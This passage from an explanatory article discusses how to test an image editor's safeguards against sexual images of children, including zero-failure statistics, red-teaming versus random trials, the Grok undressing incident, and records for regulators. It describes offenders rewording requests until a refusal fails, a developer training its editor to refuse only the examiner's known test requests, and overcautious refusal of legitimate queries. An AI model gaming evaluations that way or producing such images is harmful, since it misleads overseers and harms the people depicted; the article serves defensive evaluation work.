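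Cedar can also test each component separately. It can run its age estimator on ordinary family photographs and its nudity detector on lawful pictures of adults, and ask a hotline to test its abuse classifier on confirmed material. For the image model, according to Mithani, Thorn's rule is to assume that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can combine the two. The rule doesn't measure how easily the model would do so.

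Testing the components separately can greatly overestimate how well they work together. Suppose Cedar's refusals stop 99% of prohibited requests, and its output filter catches 90% of prohibited pictures. If the two fail independently, one prohibited request in 1,000 succeeds. If they tend to fail on the same requests, the filter might catch only half of the pictures that reach it, and one in 200 would succeed, even though the separate tests would give the same results.

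### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose Cedar sends 300 prohibited requests, having arranged for the test to be lawful, and the editor refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 1%, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than one time in 20. Statisticians express this by giving an upper limit with 95% confidence, which for n trials without a failure is

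1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the limit is just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests would still produce 10,000 failures, and a user who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Refusals without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
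| 300,000 | About 0.001% | Up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower, even zero, so a small test with no failures can't distinguish an excellent safeguard from a mediocre one. If the editor had failed once in the 300 trials, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%, and Cedar would also have had to deal with an illegal image.

The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the editor will receive, but hostile users change a request until something works, repeat it, and tell other people. If ten of 10,000 ways of wording a request always succeed, a random test of 300 would miss all ten about 74% of the time. Once an offender publishes one of the ten, the failure rate for everyone who copies it is 100%.

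Skilled red-teamers search for such weaknesses much as offenders do, so they are more likely than random testing to find them. But their results don't give a failure rate, because they choose requests they expect to work. A developer therefore needs random trials to estimate how the system handles ordinary misuse, and red-teaming to discover how it fails under deliberate attack. The developer should repeat both after each significant change, because a new version of the model may fail on different requests.

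### Grok and the cost of weak safeguards

In late December 2025 the social network X started letting people use xAI's chatbot Grok to edit pictures posted there. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress people, mostly women, and it publicly replied with the edited pictures, some of which showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images would not have been illegal. The group didn't examine the users' requests, and some of the original photographs may already have been revealing.

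X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users. Elon Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests, that any unexpected results might come from people manipulating its prompts, and that the company would fix such problems.

It is hard to believe that manipulation accounts for millions of pictures, though it might account for a few strange failures. The legal obstacles to testing don't excuse xAI either, because it could have tested the feature on photographs of consenting adults without making any CSAM. If even one in ten such requests had succeeded, a test of 50 requests would have had a 99.5% chance of revealing the problem.

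Regulators focused on what X had done before the launch. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, partly into whether X had assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January to examine a similar question about Grok. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, lists having "stood up to Grok and X" among the government's actions against sexual deepfakes in Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, alongside a new offence banning nudification apps.

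The incident concerned Grok's outputs and doesn't show what xAI trained it on, which is the subject of a separate lawsuit. Cleaner training data alone would not have prevented the incident, since Grok was editing photographs that people had posted.

### Records for an outside examiner

A regulator that wanted to judge Cedar would need evidence about removal and refusal for the same version of the same model. Otherwise Cedar could describe how carefully it cleaned its newest dataset and present refusal tests from an older model trained on something else. The most useful records would be:

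- **The dataset.** Which hash lists and classifiers Cedar used, on what dates and at what thresholds, and how many items it flagged, confirmed, reported and deleted.
- **The link to the model.** Which version of the dataset Cedar used to train which version of the model, including any later training on other data.
- **The tests.** How many requests the testers sent, how they chose them, which safeguards were switched on, where they stopped the system, and how many requests failed.
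- **The substitutes.** Which lawful stand-ins Cedar used, and why it believes the results apply to the real material.
- **Wrong refusals.** How often the editor refused legitimate requests, such as a survivor's question about the law, since a system that refuses everything would pass every other test.
- **Failures after release.** What users reported, how quickly Cedar fixed it, and whether testers then tried the same weakness again.
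- **Legal authority.** Who permitted any test that could create illegal material, under what conditions, and what happened to the results.

Cedar can publish the totals, but it should give the wording of successful attacks only to the examiner, because publishing that wording would help offenders repeat the attacks. The examiner should also choose some of the test requests. If Cedar chose them all, it could train its editor to refuse those particular requests and score perfectly.
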